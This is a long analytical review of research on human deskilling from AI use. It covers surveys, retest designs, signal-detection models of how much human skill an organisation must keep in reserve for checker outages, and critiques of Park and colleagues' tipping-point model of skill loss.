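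The drop in scores is between easy and hard problems, not between rounds, so it doesn't show that ability declined. People get fewer hard problems right with or without AI. The participants could also use ChatGPT on the problems, so the scores are weak evidence of how they would perform unaided.

The three rounds had 21, 36 and 23 volunteers, and people joined and left between rounds, so a change in the averages could come from a change in who took part. The first three percentages correspond to 20, 17 and 14 right answers out of 21, while the last corresponds to 11 out of 23, so they may not all describe the same group. The study had no comparison group without AI. Hümmer and colleagues call it an exploratory pilot and make no causal claim.

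On the paper's hardest problem, the share of people who believed their answer was right was about 35 percentage points higher than the share who were right. People working with AI can be badly mistaken about their own results, which is a reason to doubt surveys that ask them about their skills.

### Asking people about their skills

Much of the current evidence on deskilling consists of such surveys. In a 2026 survey reported by Scientific American, 70 percent of US nurses and 77 percent of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The survey measured worry, which can be greater or less than the actual loss of skill warrants. The surveyed airline pilots, for instance, underestimated how far their skills had slipped.

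*Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) gives two reasons for distrusting people's reports of their own decline: they may be unaware of it, and they tend to play it down because it makes them look bad. The researchers therefore asked what people did to maintain their skills, which is easier to report accurately, though the answers don't show whether those efforts work.

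Beginners have the further difficulty of having little to compare themselves with. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, most said that learning with AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. One expected never to be as good as someone who grew up without AI. The programming experiment suggests they may be right, but none of them can know how well they would have learned without AI.

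Repeating a survey does not solve this. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed professional software engineers twice, six months apart, and 95 completed both rounds. This is a good way to track changes in their work and opinions, but if an engineer's skill and standards declined together, the answers could stay the same.

Managers usually have even less evidence of skill loss, because they mostly see results produced with the tool switched on. When the Finnish managers decided to remove the software, they did not know how much their accountants had come to rely on it. A survey in which most managers reported no loss of skill would therefore be weak evidence that none had occurred.

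Managers can, however, give useful answers to factual questions. They should know whether anybody has tested the staff without AI in the past year, how many people took the test, and how many passed. The US auditors who visited nine airlines learned more by asking for such records than they could have by asking whether pilots flew well. The Next Web reports a prediction by the research firm Gartner that half of organisations would require "AI-free" skills assessments through 2026. If employers do this and keep the results, they will have better evidence than opinions.

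### The missing test of experienced programmers

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested experienced programmers without AI, let them work with it for months or years, and then retested them without it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of AI's effects on human judgement, describes the evidence on deskilling in software engineering as limited to industry data and self-reports. The contested Polish colonoscopy study is still the closest to such a test in any profession.

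Many programmers no longer want to work without AI, which makes it hard to measure how well they can. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, began an experiment in August 2025 to measure how much AI speeds developers up, which requires them to do some tasks without it. So many declined to take part for that reason that METR considers the results unreliable. A test of skill would have the same problem. The people most dependent on AI would probably be the first to refuse, so the results would understate the loss.

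People who agree to work without their tools may still use them. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35 percent of the group that was supposed to work without AI used it. After stricter warnings, about 25 percent still did. The researchers had to move to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens. Any unaided test that programmers take unsupervised at home is likely to overstate what they can do.

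The number of people needed is not the obstacle. When each person takes the test twice, the number required for an 80 percent chance of detecting a change, at the usual 5 percent significance level, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2(1 − r) / d²

Here d is the change in score, measured in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between a person's two scores. If r is 0.7 and d is 0.3, a modest loss, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.6 / 0.09, or about 52 people, which is the size of Shen and Tamkin's whole sample.

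Testing those 52 people would show whether scores fell but not whether AI was responsible. That would require two groups to compare, with about 105 people in each. Programmers who still write everything by hand are now few and unusual, so they would make a poor comparison group. An employer could instead give half its programmers, chosen at random, regular work without AI and test everyone a year later. The result would show how much such practice protects their skills, which the employer would need to know before deciding how much skill to keep.

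The first score is harder to obtain. Most experienced programmers already use AI, so a test today would miss any loss that has already occurred. But many software companies gave applicants programming tests before 2022 and may still have the results. They could give the same people a similar test now. Applicants often practise for weeks before an interview, so some decline would be normal even in someone who had never used AI, and the company would have to allow for that before attributing any decline to AI.

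## A method for calculating how much human skill must be held in reserve

Testing programmers without AI shows an employer how skilled they are, but not whether they are skilled enough. That depends on how many errors they need to catch, how fast their skill fades, and how soon help would arrive if the AI stopped working. Gan and Gan combine these three factors to calculate how much skill an organisation needs on the day an outage begins.

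The model covers people who look for errors alongside an automatic checker, such as engineers who review software changes that a program has already scanned. An organisation first names the type of error it must be able to catch. It then works out what evidence its reviewers would still have without the checker, and whether their skill would last until the checker was available again or new reviewers were ready.

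### Hits, false alarms and d'

A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error, so the share of errors caught (the *hit rate*) is a poor measure of skill by itself. A test also has to count the *false-alarm rate*, the share of correct work that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, combines the two in the sensitivity index:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

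The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(5%) is −1.645 and z(90%) is 1.282.

The formula assumes that each piece of work looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who rejects anything above some threshold. Faulty work looks more suspicious than sound work on average, but the two overlap. The index d' is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, and is zero for a reviewer who guesses. A reviewer who lowers the threshold will catch more errors and raise more false alarms, but d' should stay the same.

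In Gan and Gan's main example, reviewers working without the checker catch 50 percent of errors and wrongly reject 5 percent of correct work. Their d' is 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. To catch 90 percent of errors with the same false-alarm rate, they would need a d' of 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.926.

### How much comes from the people

An organisation also needs to know how much of its result with the checker on comes from the people. Gan and Gan assume that people and the checker supply independent evidence, in which case the squares of d' add up:

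d'² = baseline evidence + human capability + checker's contribution

Baseline evidence is what people could detect without any training in this task, for instance from elementary tests. Human capability is what training and practice add. The squares add because d'² is proportional to precision, and precision adds across independent measurements, which is also why an average of several measurements is more precise than a single one.

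For the organisation in the example, the sum looks like this:

| | Checker off | Checker on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline evidence | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Human capability | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| Checker's contribution | 0 | 6.25 |
| Total (d'²) | 2.71 | 8.96 |
| d' | 1.645 | 2.993 |
| Errors caught, at 5% false alarms | 50.0% | 91.1% |

The 90 percent target requires a d'² of 2.926², or 8.56. Subtracting the baseline of 0.25 leaves 8.31 for the people to supply. That is about 3.4 times the 2.46 they have now, and nearly as much as they and the checker have combined.

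The organisation can check the assumption of independence by scoring the checker alone on the same cases. Suppose the checker's own d'² is 6.25, but switching it on raises the reviewers' d'² by only 4. The shortfall of 2.25 could arise because the reviewers and the checker rely on the same evidence, or because the reviewers defer to the checker and stop using their own judgement. Some of it may also arise because the checker reports only a pass or a fail. The test therefore picks up automation bias but cannot separate it from these other causes.

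### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

A better checker makes extra human skill less valuable on ordinary days, and d' can be used to calculate by how much. With the checker off, one more unit of capability would raise the share of errors caught by the reviewers in the example from 50 to 61 percent. With it on, the gain would be only about two percentage points, and with the best checker in Gan and Gan's simulation, which contributes 16 instead of 6.25, about a tenth of a point. Practice costs the same in each case, so an organisation that weighs its cost against the errors it prevents will provide less of it as checkers improve.

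Gan and Gan simulate three organisations that repeatedly make this calculation. They differ only in how good their checker is, and each bears all the losses from the errors it misses. The table shows each organisation after a long period without an outage, and then during one.

| Checker | Human capability | Caught with checker on | Caught when outage starts | After 1 period | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
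| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakest | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These are model outcomes, not measured failure rates. The staff with the best checker get a little training but no routine practice, and when the outage starts they do little better than untrained people, who would catch 12.6 percent. The staff recover fairly quickly because new training in the simulation takes effect after one period. With a longer delay, detection would stay low for longer.

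Over the whole simulation, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. It does worse only during outages, when it misses 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent. The better checker is clearly worth having if all missed errors do similar harm, but minimising the average miss rate is the wrong goal if an error missed during an outage could be catastrophic.

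The checker in the simulation is down a fifth of the time, in outages averaging about eight periods, which makes it far less reliable than the British flight-plan system. Rarer outages would give an organisation even less reason to pay for skill, so the simulation may overstate how much skill a cost-minimising firm would keep.

An organisation can avoid the problem by setting a minimum level of skill. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of always keeping enough skill to catch half the errors without the checker. The rule adds no cost for the organisations with the two weaker checkers, because they keep that much skill anyway. It raises costs by about 15 percent for the organisation with the best checker, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period. That is a third less than the 1.203 spent by the organisation with the middle checker, which would therefore do better to buy the best checker and maintain the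 minimum than to keep a worse checker for the sake of practice.

### When the result fails

A better checker generally makes extra human skill less valuable, but it can do the opposite when an organisation tolerates a false-alarm rate below 2.28 percent. Reviewers then reject only work that looks extremely suspicious, and most errors fall well short of that threshold. Each increase in evidence can bring more errors up to it than the last. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, raising d'² from 0.5 to 1.5 lifts detection from 5.3 to 13.5 percent, and raising it to 2.5 lifts detection to 22.8 percent, a slightly larger gain.

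This exception matters only when the checker is poor. Gan and Gan prove that a better checker still reduces investment in skill if the existing checker and the baseline evidence alone catch at least half the errors. Few organisations would rely on a checker that did worse.

A more important exception is a checker whose output only an expert can interpret. A scanner that lists 200 possible faults may help a skilled engineer a great deal and a beginner hardly at all. The organisation can test whether the checker adds more to the d'² of people who score well without it than to the d'² of those who score poorly. If it does, skill and checker reinforce each other, and the result may not hold.

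### The reserve rule

Meeting the target on the first day of an outage is not enough if skill fades before help arrives. Suppose a share q of human capability, the *survival rate*, remains from one period to the next. Training that starts when the outage starts first takes effect L periods later, which is the lead time. The organisation then has q times its original capability after one period and q² times after two. Just before the new training takes effect, it has q^(L − 1) times the original. For that last amount to be enough, it must start with

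required capability × q^−(L − 1)

With a survival rate of 0.9 and a lead time of four periods, an organisation that starts with the required amount of skill, 1, sees it fall to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729. To have 1 left at the end, it must start with 1 / 0.9³, or 1.372. The exponent is three because the first of the four decisions comes before any skill has faded.

The multiplier grows quickly when skill fades fast and training is slow:

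| Survival rate per period | Lead time 2 | Lead time 4 | Lead time 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.43 |
| 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.37 | 2.09 |
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.95 | 4.77 |

For the 90 percent target, a multiplier of 1.372 raises the required capability from 8.31 to 11.40. The reviewers would have to catch about 96 percent of errors unaided at the start of the outage to still catch 90 percent three periods later.

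Training already under way reduces the reserve an organisation needs. If a group of trainees who will add 0.2 is due to finish one period into the outage, the organisation in the first example needs to start with 1.15 instead of 1.372.

The rule cautiously assumes that skill keeps fading during the outage, even though people are then doing the work by hand and presumably getting better at it. Gan and Gan acknowledge that the requirement is smaller if manual work maintains skill. But reviewers who never find out which errors they missed may learn little from manual work, and experienced staff can leave during a long outage, which also lowers the survival rate.

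An organisation can also manage with less skill by changing how it works during an outage. It may be able to use a second checker or postpone decisions until the first is back. It can also tell reviewers to reject more work. Allowing them to wrongly reject 20 percent of correct work instead of 5 percent lowers the capability needed for the 90 percent target from 8.31 to 4.26. However, staff then have four times as many false alarms to sort out while they are already doing the checker's work.

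### Estimating survival and lead time

Training records give a first estimate of the lead time, which is how long trainees take to become competent. This estimate errs on the safe side because people can be useful before they are fully trained. AVweb's *GAO: Air Traffic Controller Shortage Persists Despite 200,000 Applicants* reports that a US air traffic controller, for example, takes up to six years to become fully certified. Organisations may hold such records without making full use of them. GAO, which audits US government programmes for Congress, found that the FAA does not consistently use its data on recruiting and training controllers to assess how well those efforts are working.

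To estimate the survival rate, an organisation must test the same people at least twice without the checker. If they had no practice or training in between, the survival rate is the later capability divided by the earlier one. They usually have had some, so Gan and Gan suggest a regression that predicts each score from the previous score and from records of practice and training. The coefficient on the previous score is the survival rate, and the other coefficients measure how much each kind of practice or training adds.

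Chance errors in the earlier score make skill look less durable than it is, because someone who was lucky the first time will probably do worse the second time even without losing any skill. Gan and Gan's remedy is to split each test in half and use one half to correct for the luck in the other.

Even a careful retest can leave the survival rate very uncertain. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* reports that beginners tested after a year had kept 68 percent of their reduction in errors, with a confidence interval from 25 to 92 percent. These are not d'² scores, but if they were yearly survival rates and the lead time was three years, the central estimate would require a reserve of 2.2 times the requirement. The interval would give a range from 1.2 to 16 times, which is too wide for an organisation to plan with.

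The survival rate of 0.9 in the example is hypothetical, but it is close to Tatel's estimate for skills with a physical component, a loss of about 10 percent a month. At that rate, and with a lead time of six years, the rule would require a reserve nearly 1,800 times as large as the capability needed, which is more skill than anyone can have. For jobs that take years to learn, an organisation therefore has to keep people in practice or keep training new ones, because it cannot build up a large enough stock of skill and leave it unused.

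The rule also assumes that skill fades by the same share in every period. If skill fades quickly at first and slowly later, as some older studies suggest, a survival rate estimated over a year will understate the loss in the first month without practice.

To test whether the checker caused the loss, which a survival rate does not show, Gan and Gan propose introducing the checker to teams in random order and testing everyone without it before and after. Results from the teams still waiting would show how much scores change for other reasons, which the Polish colonoscopy study could not show.

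### Planting errors to test people

Real errors are often too rare or too hard to confirm to provide enough test cases. An organisation can instead plant known errors, called *seeded errors*, in work it has otherwise verified. Simulator tests for reactor operators use planted faults in a similar way.

Airports test security officers' ability to detect threats every day. Many X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto pictures of passengers' bags, then show the officer whether the response was a hit or a miss (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). At many airports under EU rules, officers whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

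The planted cases have to look real, because officers who learn to spot flaws in them can score well without being good at finding weapons. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) asked 51 officers to rate 600 images with planted threats from their own airport. After a correction for how the researchers chose the images, 34 percent showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent for loose items in a tray and 8 percent for bags.

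People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers, and none reported noticing the added scans. Six of them later read all 100 scans in an announced test, in which half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12 percent of the cancers.

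False alarms rose too, from 20 to 27 percent, though that could be chance. The two results convert to a d'² of about 1.9 in ordinary work and 3.2 in the test. The radiologists had computer-aided marks on the scans both times, so neither figure measures their unaided skill. But the gap is a good reason to prefer planted cases to announced examinations. A hospital that calculated its reserve from the announced test would have used a d'² about 70 percent higher than its radiologists showed at work.

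Evans and colleagues had to invent names and records for the planted scans and keep them out of the official reports. Each radiologist saw only about eight planted scans, so the method could assess the group but not individuals.

### Why 200 cases are too few

A test with 100 errors and 100 correct cases would take a reviewer a good deal of time and give only a rough estimate of d'². For the organisation in the main example, Gan and Gan put the standard error at about 0.8. That is small enough to distinguish the organisation's d'² of 2.71 from the 8.56 that the 90 percent target requires, but too large to detect one period's loss, which in the simulation is 15 percent of 2.46, or 0.37.

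Most of the uncertainty comes from the correct cases. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a reviewer wrongly rejects about five of the 100 correct cases, and a chance difference of two in either direction would change the score considerably. Using 400 correct cases instead of 100 reduces the standard error of d' from about 0.25 to 0.16. This takes little extra effort because correct cases are usually easier to find than errors.

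To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a loss of 0.37 at the usual 5 percent significance level, an organisation would need about 7,000 errors and 7,000 correct cases in each of two tests. If it waited five periods without practice, the loss would grow to 1.37, and about 400 of each would be enough. It could also pool many reviewers' results, but it would then learn only about the group as a whole.

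A change in caution can also look like a change in skill. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, had airport officers inspect some images as usual and others under instructions to clear a bag only if they recognised every object as harmless. Among the 21 officers who flagged more bags under these instructions, average d' for unfamiliar weapons fell from 1.63 to 1.27. That is a drop of nearly 40 percent in d'² within half an hour, which is too fast to be skill atrophy.

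The formula assumes that faulty and correct work vary equally in how suspicious they look. Weapons in bags seem to vary much more than harmless contents, probably because some are obvious and others are nearly hidden. Gan and Gan recommend checking this assumption and using a different index if it fails.

The same problem makes it less useful to tell reviewers to reject more during an outage. When the officers' false-alarm rate rose from 9 to 25 percent, their hit rate on unfamiliar weapons rose from 58 to 71 percent, while the formula would have predicted a rise to about 81 percent.

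### Which workers a firm keeps in practice

Gan and Gan calculate how much capability an organisation needs, but not which employees should have it. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) address that question in *Managing the Human Fallback*. In their model, a firm decides how much of each worker's task to leave to an AI that does it better. Involving the worker lowers output today but builds skill for when the AI fails.

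AI can improve in capability, which is how good its output is when it works, and in reliability, which is how often it works. If workers cannot change jobs, a more capable future AI has no effect on how much practice the firm gives them now, because the firm needs their skill only when the AI is down, and its capability doesn't matter then. A more reliable future AI does reduce the practice they get now.

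In Gan and Gan's model, by contrast, a better checker reduces practice even if it breaks down just as often, because people practice by catching errors alongside it on ordinary days. Their model suits reviewers who work with a checker, while Singh and colleagues' model better suits someone who takes over only when the machine stops.

In Singh and colleagues' model, the firm gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, because they improve the most for a given amount of practice and the firm spends less on them for each gain in skill. It aims to bring everyone up to the same level and gives no practice to those who would stay above that level without it. But each worker in the model covers only their own task. A real firm might well spend less by keeping a few experts in practice to cover for everyone.

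The result can reverse when workers are free to leave and firms cannot compete on pay. Firms then attract people by offering jobs that build skill, and skilled workers have the most to gain from such jobs, so practice shifts towards workers just below the AI's level. A rival can also hire the people a firm has trained. In one numerical example, one of two identical firms ends up involving its workers fully and the other not at all. The second earns more per worker (7.732 against 7.465) because it benefits from skill that the first has paid for.

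The model also puts a number on Bainbridge's point that reliable machines leave people with little practice. The level of involvement that keeps a worker's skill constant, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

erosion rate / (learning rate × chance of AI failure + erosion rate)

The formula gives 0.57 if the AI fails 45 percent of the time and 0.92 if it fails 5 percent of the time, using the rates from one of the paper's examples (0.3 for erosion and 0.5 for learning). The firm would have to give up most of the benefit of a reliable AI to keep its workers' skill from declining. This follows from the assumption that workers learn partly by handling real failures. Pilots and reactor operators can train on simulators, which supply as many failures as the trainer wants, so the formula is too pessimistic for them.

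### Who pays for skill that is seldom used

Individual workers have little reason to preserve the skill on their own. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) points out that when an AI's advice is usually right, accepting it is rational each time, but always accepting it removes the practice that makes people experts.

Firms have less reason to preserve human skill when somebody else bears the damage. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organisation with the middle checker that pays for only 30 percent of the harm keeps a capability of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and catches 23 percent of errors instead of 50 when an outage starts.

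*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) examines whether liability insurance could help. A client who receives a fluent report cannot tell whether the firm still has anyone able to catch the AI's mistakes. The firm can promise to pay damages for errors, which costs less if it has kept its skill because it expects to pay less often. But if an insurer covers the promise and charges skilled and unskilled firms the same premium, both can afford to make the promise, so it no longer helps the client tell them apart.

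Bauer proposes that insurers audit the firms. Suppose a firm has 1 million euros of its own at stake, an insurer can cover another 10 million, and an audit has a 50 percent chance of revealing how skilled the firm is. If the insurer adds no margin to its premiums, the amount that helps clients distinguish good firms from bad is 1 + 0.5 × 10, or 6 million. Without audits, that amount is only the firm's own 1 million, however much insurance the firm buys.

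Bauer envisions audits of training logs, drills and staff rosters. An insurer would learn more from the results of tests of how well staff work without the AI, and asking for those results would give firms a financial reason to run the tests.

### Time pressure, coordination and unfamiliar failures

Neither model includes a deadline. Gan and Gan measure whether people detect an error but not how long they take, and they advise organisations to time the decisions separately. Singh and colleagues count slow work as lower output, but in their model late work never loses all its value. The British flight-plan staff might have passed a test of accuracy, but they were far too slow.

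The models also leave out coordination. Singh and colleagues assume that workers do not affect one another's output, and Gan and Gan treat each skill as a separate detection task. In a real outage, people have to divide up the work and agree on how to handle the errors they find, and some of the people needed may be in short supply. Gan and Gan give an example from ICLR, an AI research conference. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of reviewers more than doubled while submissions rose by 60 percent, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make the decisions, rose by only 32 percent. Counting only reviewers would have suggested that the conference had spare capacity.

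The most serious omission is probably unfamiliar failures. The reserve rule applies to types of error the organisation has named in advance and outages it has recognised. In Sterchi and colleagues' experiment, officers found 79 percent of the weapons they knew from training and 58 percent of those they did not, with the same false-alarm rate. Measured by d'², they were nearly twice as capable with familiar weapons. An airport that tested its officers only on familiar weapons would overestimate its reserve by about that factor.

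Gan and Gan recommend testing people on the cases they would face in an outage. A checker may fail because the work has changed, leaving reviewers to handle unfamiliar errors without it. An organisation can partly prepare by planting errors that its staff have not seen before, but it cannot plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of. It could hold more skill than the rule requires as a precaution, though neither model can be used to calculate how much more. Both models also assume that an organisation can rebuild lost skill by paying for practice, which may not be true if too much has been lost.

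## Whether lost skill comes back: a model with a tipping point

An organisation that can always rebuild lost skill risks only a period of poor performance while people retrain. Park and colleagues argue that a society can pass a point beyond which rebuilding is no longer practical. In the model they published in March 2026, people who hand too much of their work to AI lose nearly all their ability and barely recover it, even if they stop using AI.

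### Two equations for skill and delegation

The model follows two quantities that run from 0 to 1. H is human capability, where 1 means full competence, and D is delegation, the share of tasks people leave to the AI. The first equation gives the speed at which capability changes:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The term before the minus sign represents learning, and α sets its speed. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − D), and they learn more slowly as they approach full competence (1 − H). The factor (H + ε) makes learning roughly proportional to what people already know, on the reasoning that nobody can learn calculus without algebra. ε, set to 0.01 in the model, represents what people can learn from scratch. The term after the minus sign represents forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more.

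The second equation gives the speed at which delegation changes:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

K is the AI's capability, where 1 is the level of a human expert. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (K − H), and they also copy each other (the second term). Delegation lowers skill, which widens the AI's lead and encourages more delegation. When K is below 1, a population can therefore settle at either full skill with no delegation or no skill with full delegation, depending on where it starts.

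Relearning nearly stops when capability (H) is close to zero, because of the factor (H + ε). With no AI and the learning rate used in the simulations (0.05), H rises by about 0.013 per time step when it is 0.5, but by only 0.0005 when it is zero.

### The claimed threshold and remedies

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with random shocks to each person's skill and delegation. The people started with a capability of about 0.8 and delegated about a tenth of their work.

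| AI capability (K) | Average human capability at the end |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

Capability falls most steeply at a K of about 0.85, which the paper calls the critical threshold.

The paper also tests two remedies with K at 0.9. Making people do 20 percent of their tasks without AI raises final capability from 0.159 to 0.305, a 92 percent improvement. If the AI fails in a quarter of the time steps, final capability is 0.346 instead of 0.127, or 2.7 times as high.

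These gains look large because the starting figures are so low. Even with one AI-free day a week, the simulated people lose more than 60 percent of their initial ability, which contradicts the paper's statement that this policy preserves most human capability. Capability ends above 0.5, the level the paper treats as resilient, only with 40 percent practice.

### How the model reads the evidence

Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate β from several earlier studies. From each study, they took one figure for the decline and one for the time it took, then calculated the rate that would produce that decline in that time. Some rate will always fit a single decline perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence for the model. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates have "zero degrees of freedom".

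The paper's 38 percent decline for airline pilots matches the six of 16 Boeing 747 pilots who made an error flying the missed approach heading. But the share of pilots who fail a test doesn't measure how much skill they have lost. If pilots' skill follows a bell curve and 2 percent would have failed before automation, a 38 percent failure rate means the average pilot has lost about 1.7 standard deviations of skill. If 16 percent would have failed, the loss is about 0.7. Nobody tested these pilots earlier, so nobody knows which estimate is closer. The choice of task matters as much. Only one of the same 16 pilots failed to tune the radio beacon, which the paper's method would count as a 6 percent loss.

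For navigation, the model uses the 30 percent decline inferred from a correlation among 13 drivers, which does not establish a decline. For education, it counts the 17 percent lower exam score of pupils who used a chatbot as forgetting, although learning less belongs in the equation's learning term.

The endoscopists' 21 percent relative fall in adenoma detection is at least a change over time, though its cause is disputed. The paper converts it into a forgetting rate of 0.02 a week using a formula that leaves out learning. By that formula, people would keep less than 5 percent of their ability after three years. But the better endoscopists at the Japanese hospital improved after working with and without AI for about that long. If learning is included at the rate of 1 that the paper assumes for these estimates, and AI is used in half of all colonoscopies, capability would settle at about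 98 percent, and the model would no longer reproduce the decline.

### School mathematics and the internet

The paper's main test against data uses PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. The average mathematics score in richer countries fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. Park and colleagues fitted their first equation to 102 scores from 15 countries, using the share of people online as the measure of delegation. The fitted equation accounts for 94.6 percent of the variation.

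People can be online without delegating mathematics, and many other things changed over those 19 years. About 17 points of the 28-point drop occurred between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools. As the paper notes, scores were already falling before then, and they fell more in countries with more internet use. But those countries may also have changed their curricula or their school populations, and the paper acknowledges that the data cannot establish a cause.

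The good fit is also less impressive than it looks, because much of the variation is between countries that were already far apart in 2003, and the equation needs a starting level for each of them. Park and colleagues count these starting levels among the 16 parameters of a simple decay model, but not among the three they count for their own. They prefer their model because it scores 521 on a measure that penalises extra parameters, against 547 and 541 for two rivals (lower is better). If they took the 15 starting levels from the data, as seems likely, counting them would raise their model's score to about 590, worse than both rivals.

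Rejecting all these steps would not change the threshold, because the simulations don't use the fitted rates. They assume a learning rate of 0.05 and a forgetting rate of 0.03. The data on pilots, drivers, pupils and endoscopists therefore don't support the threshold, nor do they support the 92 percent, the 2.7-fold gain or the 0.85. Only the directions of the effects remain credible: practice preserves skill, AI failures force people to practise, and people whose skill has faded have more reason to delegate.

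### Why 0.85 is a poor policy line

In the plain equations, a fully skilled population that delegates nothing is stable until the AI reaches expert level (K = 1). If a few people try the AI, they go back to doing the work themselves because they are still better at it.

The simulation adds random shocks, which lower some people's skill or raise their delegation until the AI looks like the better choice. Those people then delegate more, and others copy them. Park and colleagues say this is why the threshold is lower, and they compare it to random disturbances tipping an ecosystem into collapse early.

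The starting point matters too. The simulated people begin at 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 is better than they are from the first step. In the equations as printed, with the simulation's rates, a population that starts there slides into dependence without any random shocks. One that starts at 0.95 and delegates 2 percent of its work returns to full skill at the same K. (The simulation also has a setting for how much of the job AI can do, which the printed equations omit.)

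The 0.85 figure therefore describes one invented population, and a regulator could not use it as a safety limit. Changing the model's settings moves it between about 0.82 and 0.92. K is also hard to measure. Park and colleagues divide an AI's scores on four tests by experts' scores, which puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023, just above 0.85. Using a lower estimate of its bar exam performance gives 0.83, just below. The paper also describes calculators as harmless, although they match experts at arithmetic, because arithmetic is a small part of what people do, a distinction that a limit on capability alone would miss.

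A cap would also not restore skill in a population that had already tipped, because the dependent state is stable at every K. The paper calls the threshold a hypothesis that long-term studies still have to test.

Where AI already equals experts, the exact threshold hardly matters, because the plain equations also predict full dependence. But those equations assume that people are free to delegate whatever a machine does better, which reactor operators can't do because their licences require regular practice.

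### How long recovery takes in the model

The paper gives three incompatible estimates of how long recovery takes. It states that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover, that returning from zero to half capability takes about 2,000 time steps, and that recovery takes 77.8 steps. The 2,000 figure is 1 divided by the starting rate of 0.0005, which assumes that learning never speeds up. Solving the first equation with no delegation gives about 92 steps.

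At the simulation's rates, skill returns slightly faster than it is lost. Full delegation takes about 92 steps to reduce capability from 0.8 to 0.05, and work without AI takes about 82 to restore it. If the loss took ten years, recovery would take about nine. Nine years without a needed skill could still be disastrous, but the model does not support a recovery time of "centuries". In the model, people stay dependent mainly because they keep delegating while the AI is available.

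### Lasting loss when people can relearn

Two other models produce lasting loss even though beginners in them learn quickly. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) describes people who copy colleagues who seem to be doing better. An expert's unaided work is worth 1, and a population of experts adopts AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than that. But once everyone relies on AI, they return to unaided work only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below 0.32, at the paper's usual settings.

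The gap arises because the first person to give up AI has little skill left. That person does worse than colleagues for a while, attracts few imitators and will probably go back to AI before regaining the skill. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the point of return to 0.49, while the speed of forgetting does not affect it. If this is right, training and supporting people who are relearning would do more to keep a return possible than slowing the original loss of skill.

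A temporary advantage can also have permanent effects. In one set of simulations, Lambiotte doubled the value of AI-assisted work from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, then returned it to 0.6. No population stayed dependent on AI when the higher value lasted 15 time units, but all did when it lasted 17, about three times as long as skills take to adjust. The model is not calibrated to data, so these numbers, like the 0.85, are not suitable as policy limits.

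*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) explains lasting skill loss through incentives. A manager chooses how much a worker uses AI, which raises output now but lowers the worker's skill later. In the paper's example, a manager who expects to stay for three years sets AI use at 26 percent, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14 percent. Under the manager's choice, the worker's skill settles at 75 percent of its potential instead of 86 percent. The "trap" occurs when the manager's choice leaves the worker worse off over a lifetime than without AI.

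At the learning rate in this example, a worker who gave up AI would regain half of the lost skill in a little over two years. The loss lasts because the manager has no reason to let the worker give up AI.

In Caosun and Aral's model, a workforce can split in two if a tool helps weak workers much more than strong ones. Workers below a certain skill level use AI for everything and end with no skill, while those above it use AI little and reach their full potential. The model assumes that using AI teaches people nothing, which does not seem to have been true of the customer-support workers.

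### People who once had the skill

Memory researchers measure what remains of a skill by *savings*, the share of the original learning time saved when a person relearns it. Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the method in the nineteenth century by memorising lists of nonsense syllables. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* compares his results with those of three later subjects. After 31 days, three of the four people had savings of 20 to 26 percent. The other had savings of 4 percent, or about 14 percent after a correction for that person's slower learning as the experiment went on. Meaningless lists should be among the easiest things to forget, so savings for professional skills are probably higher.

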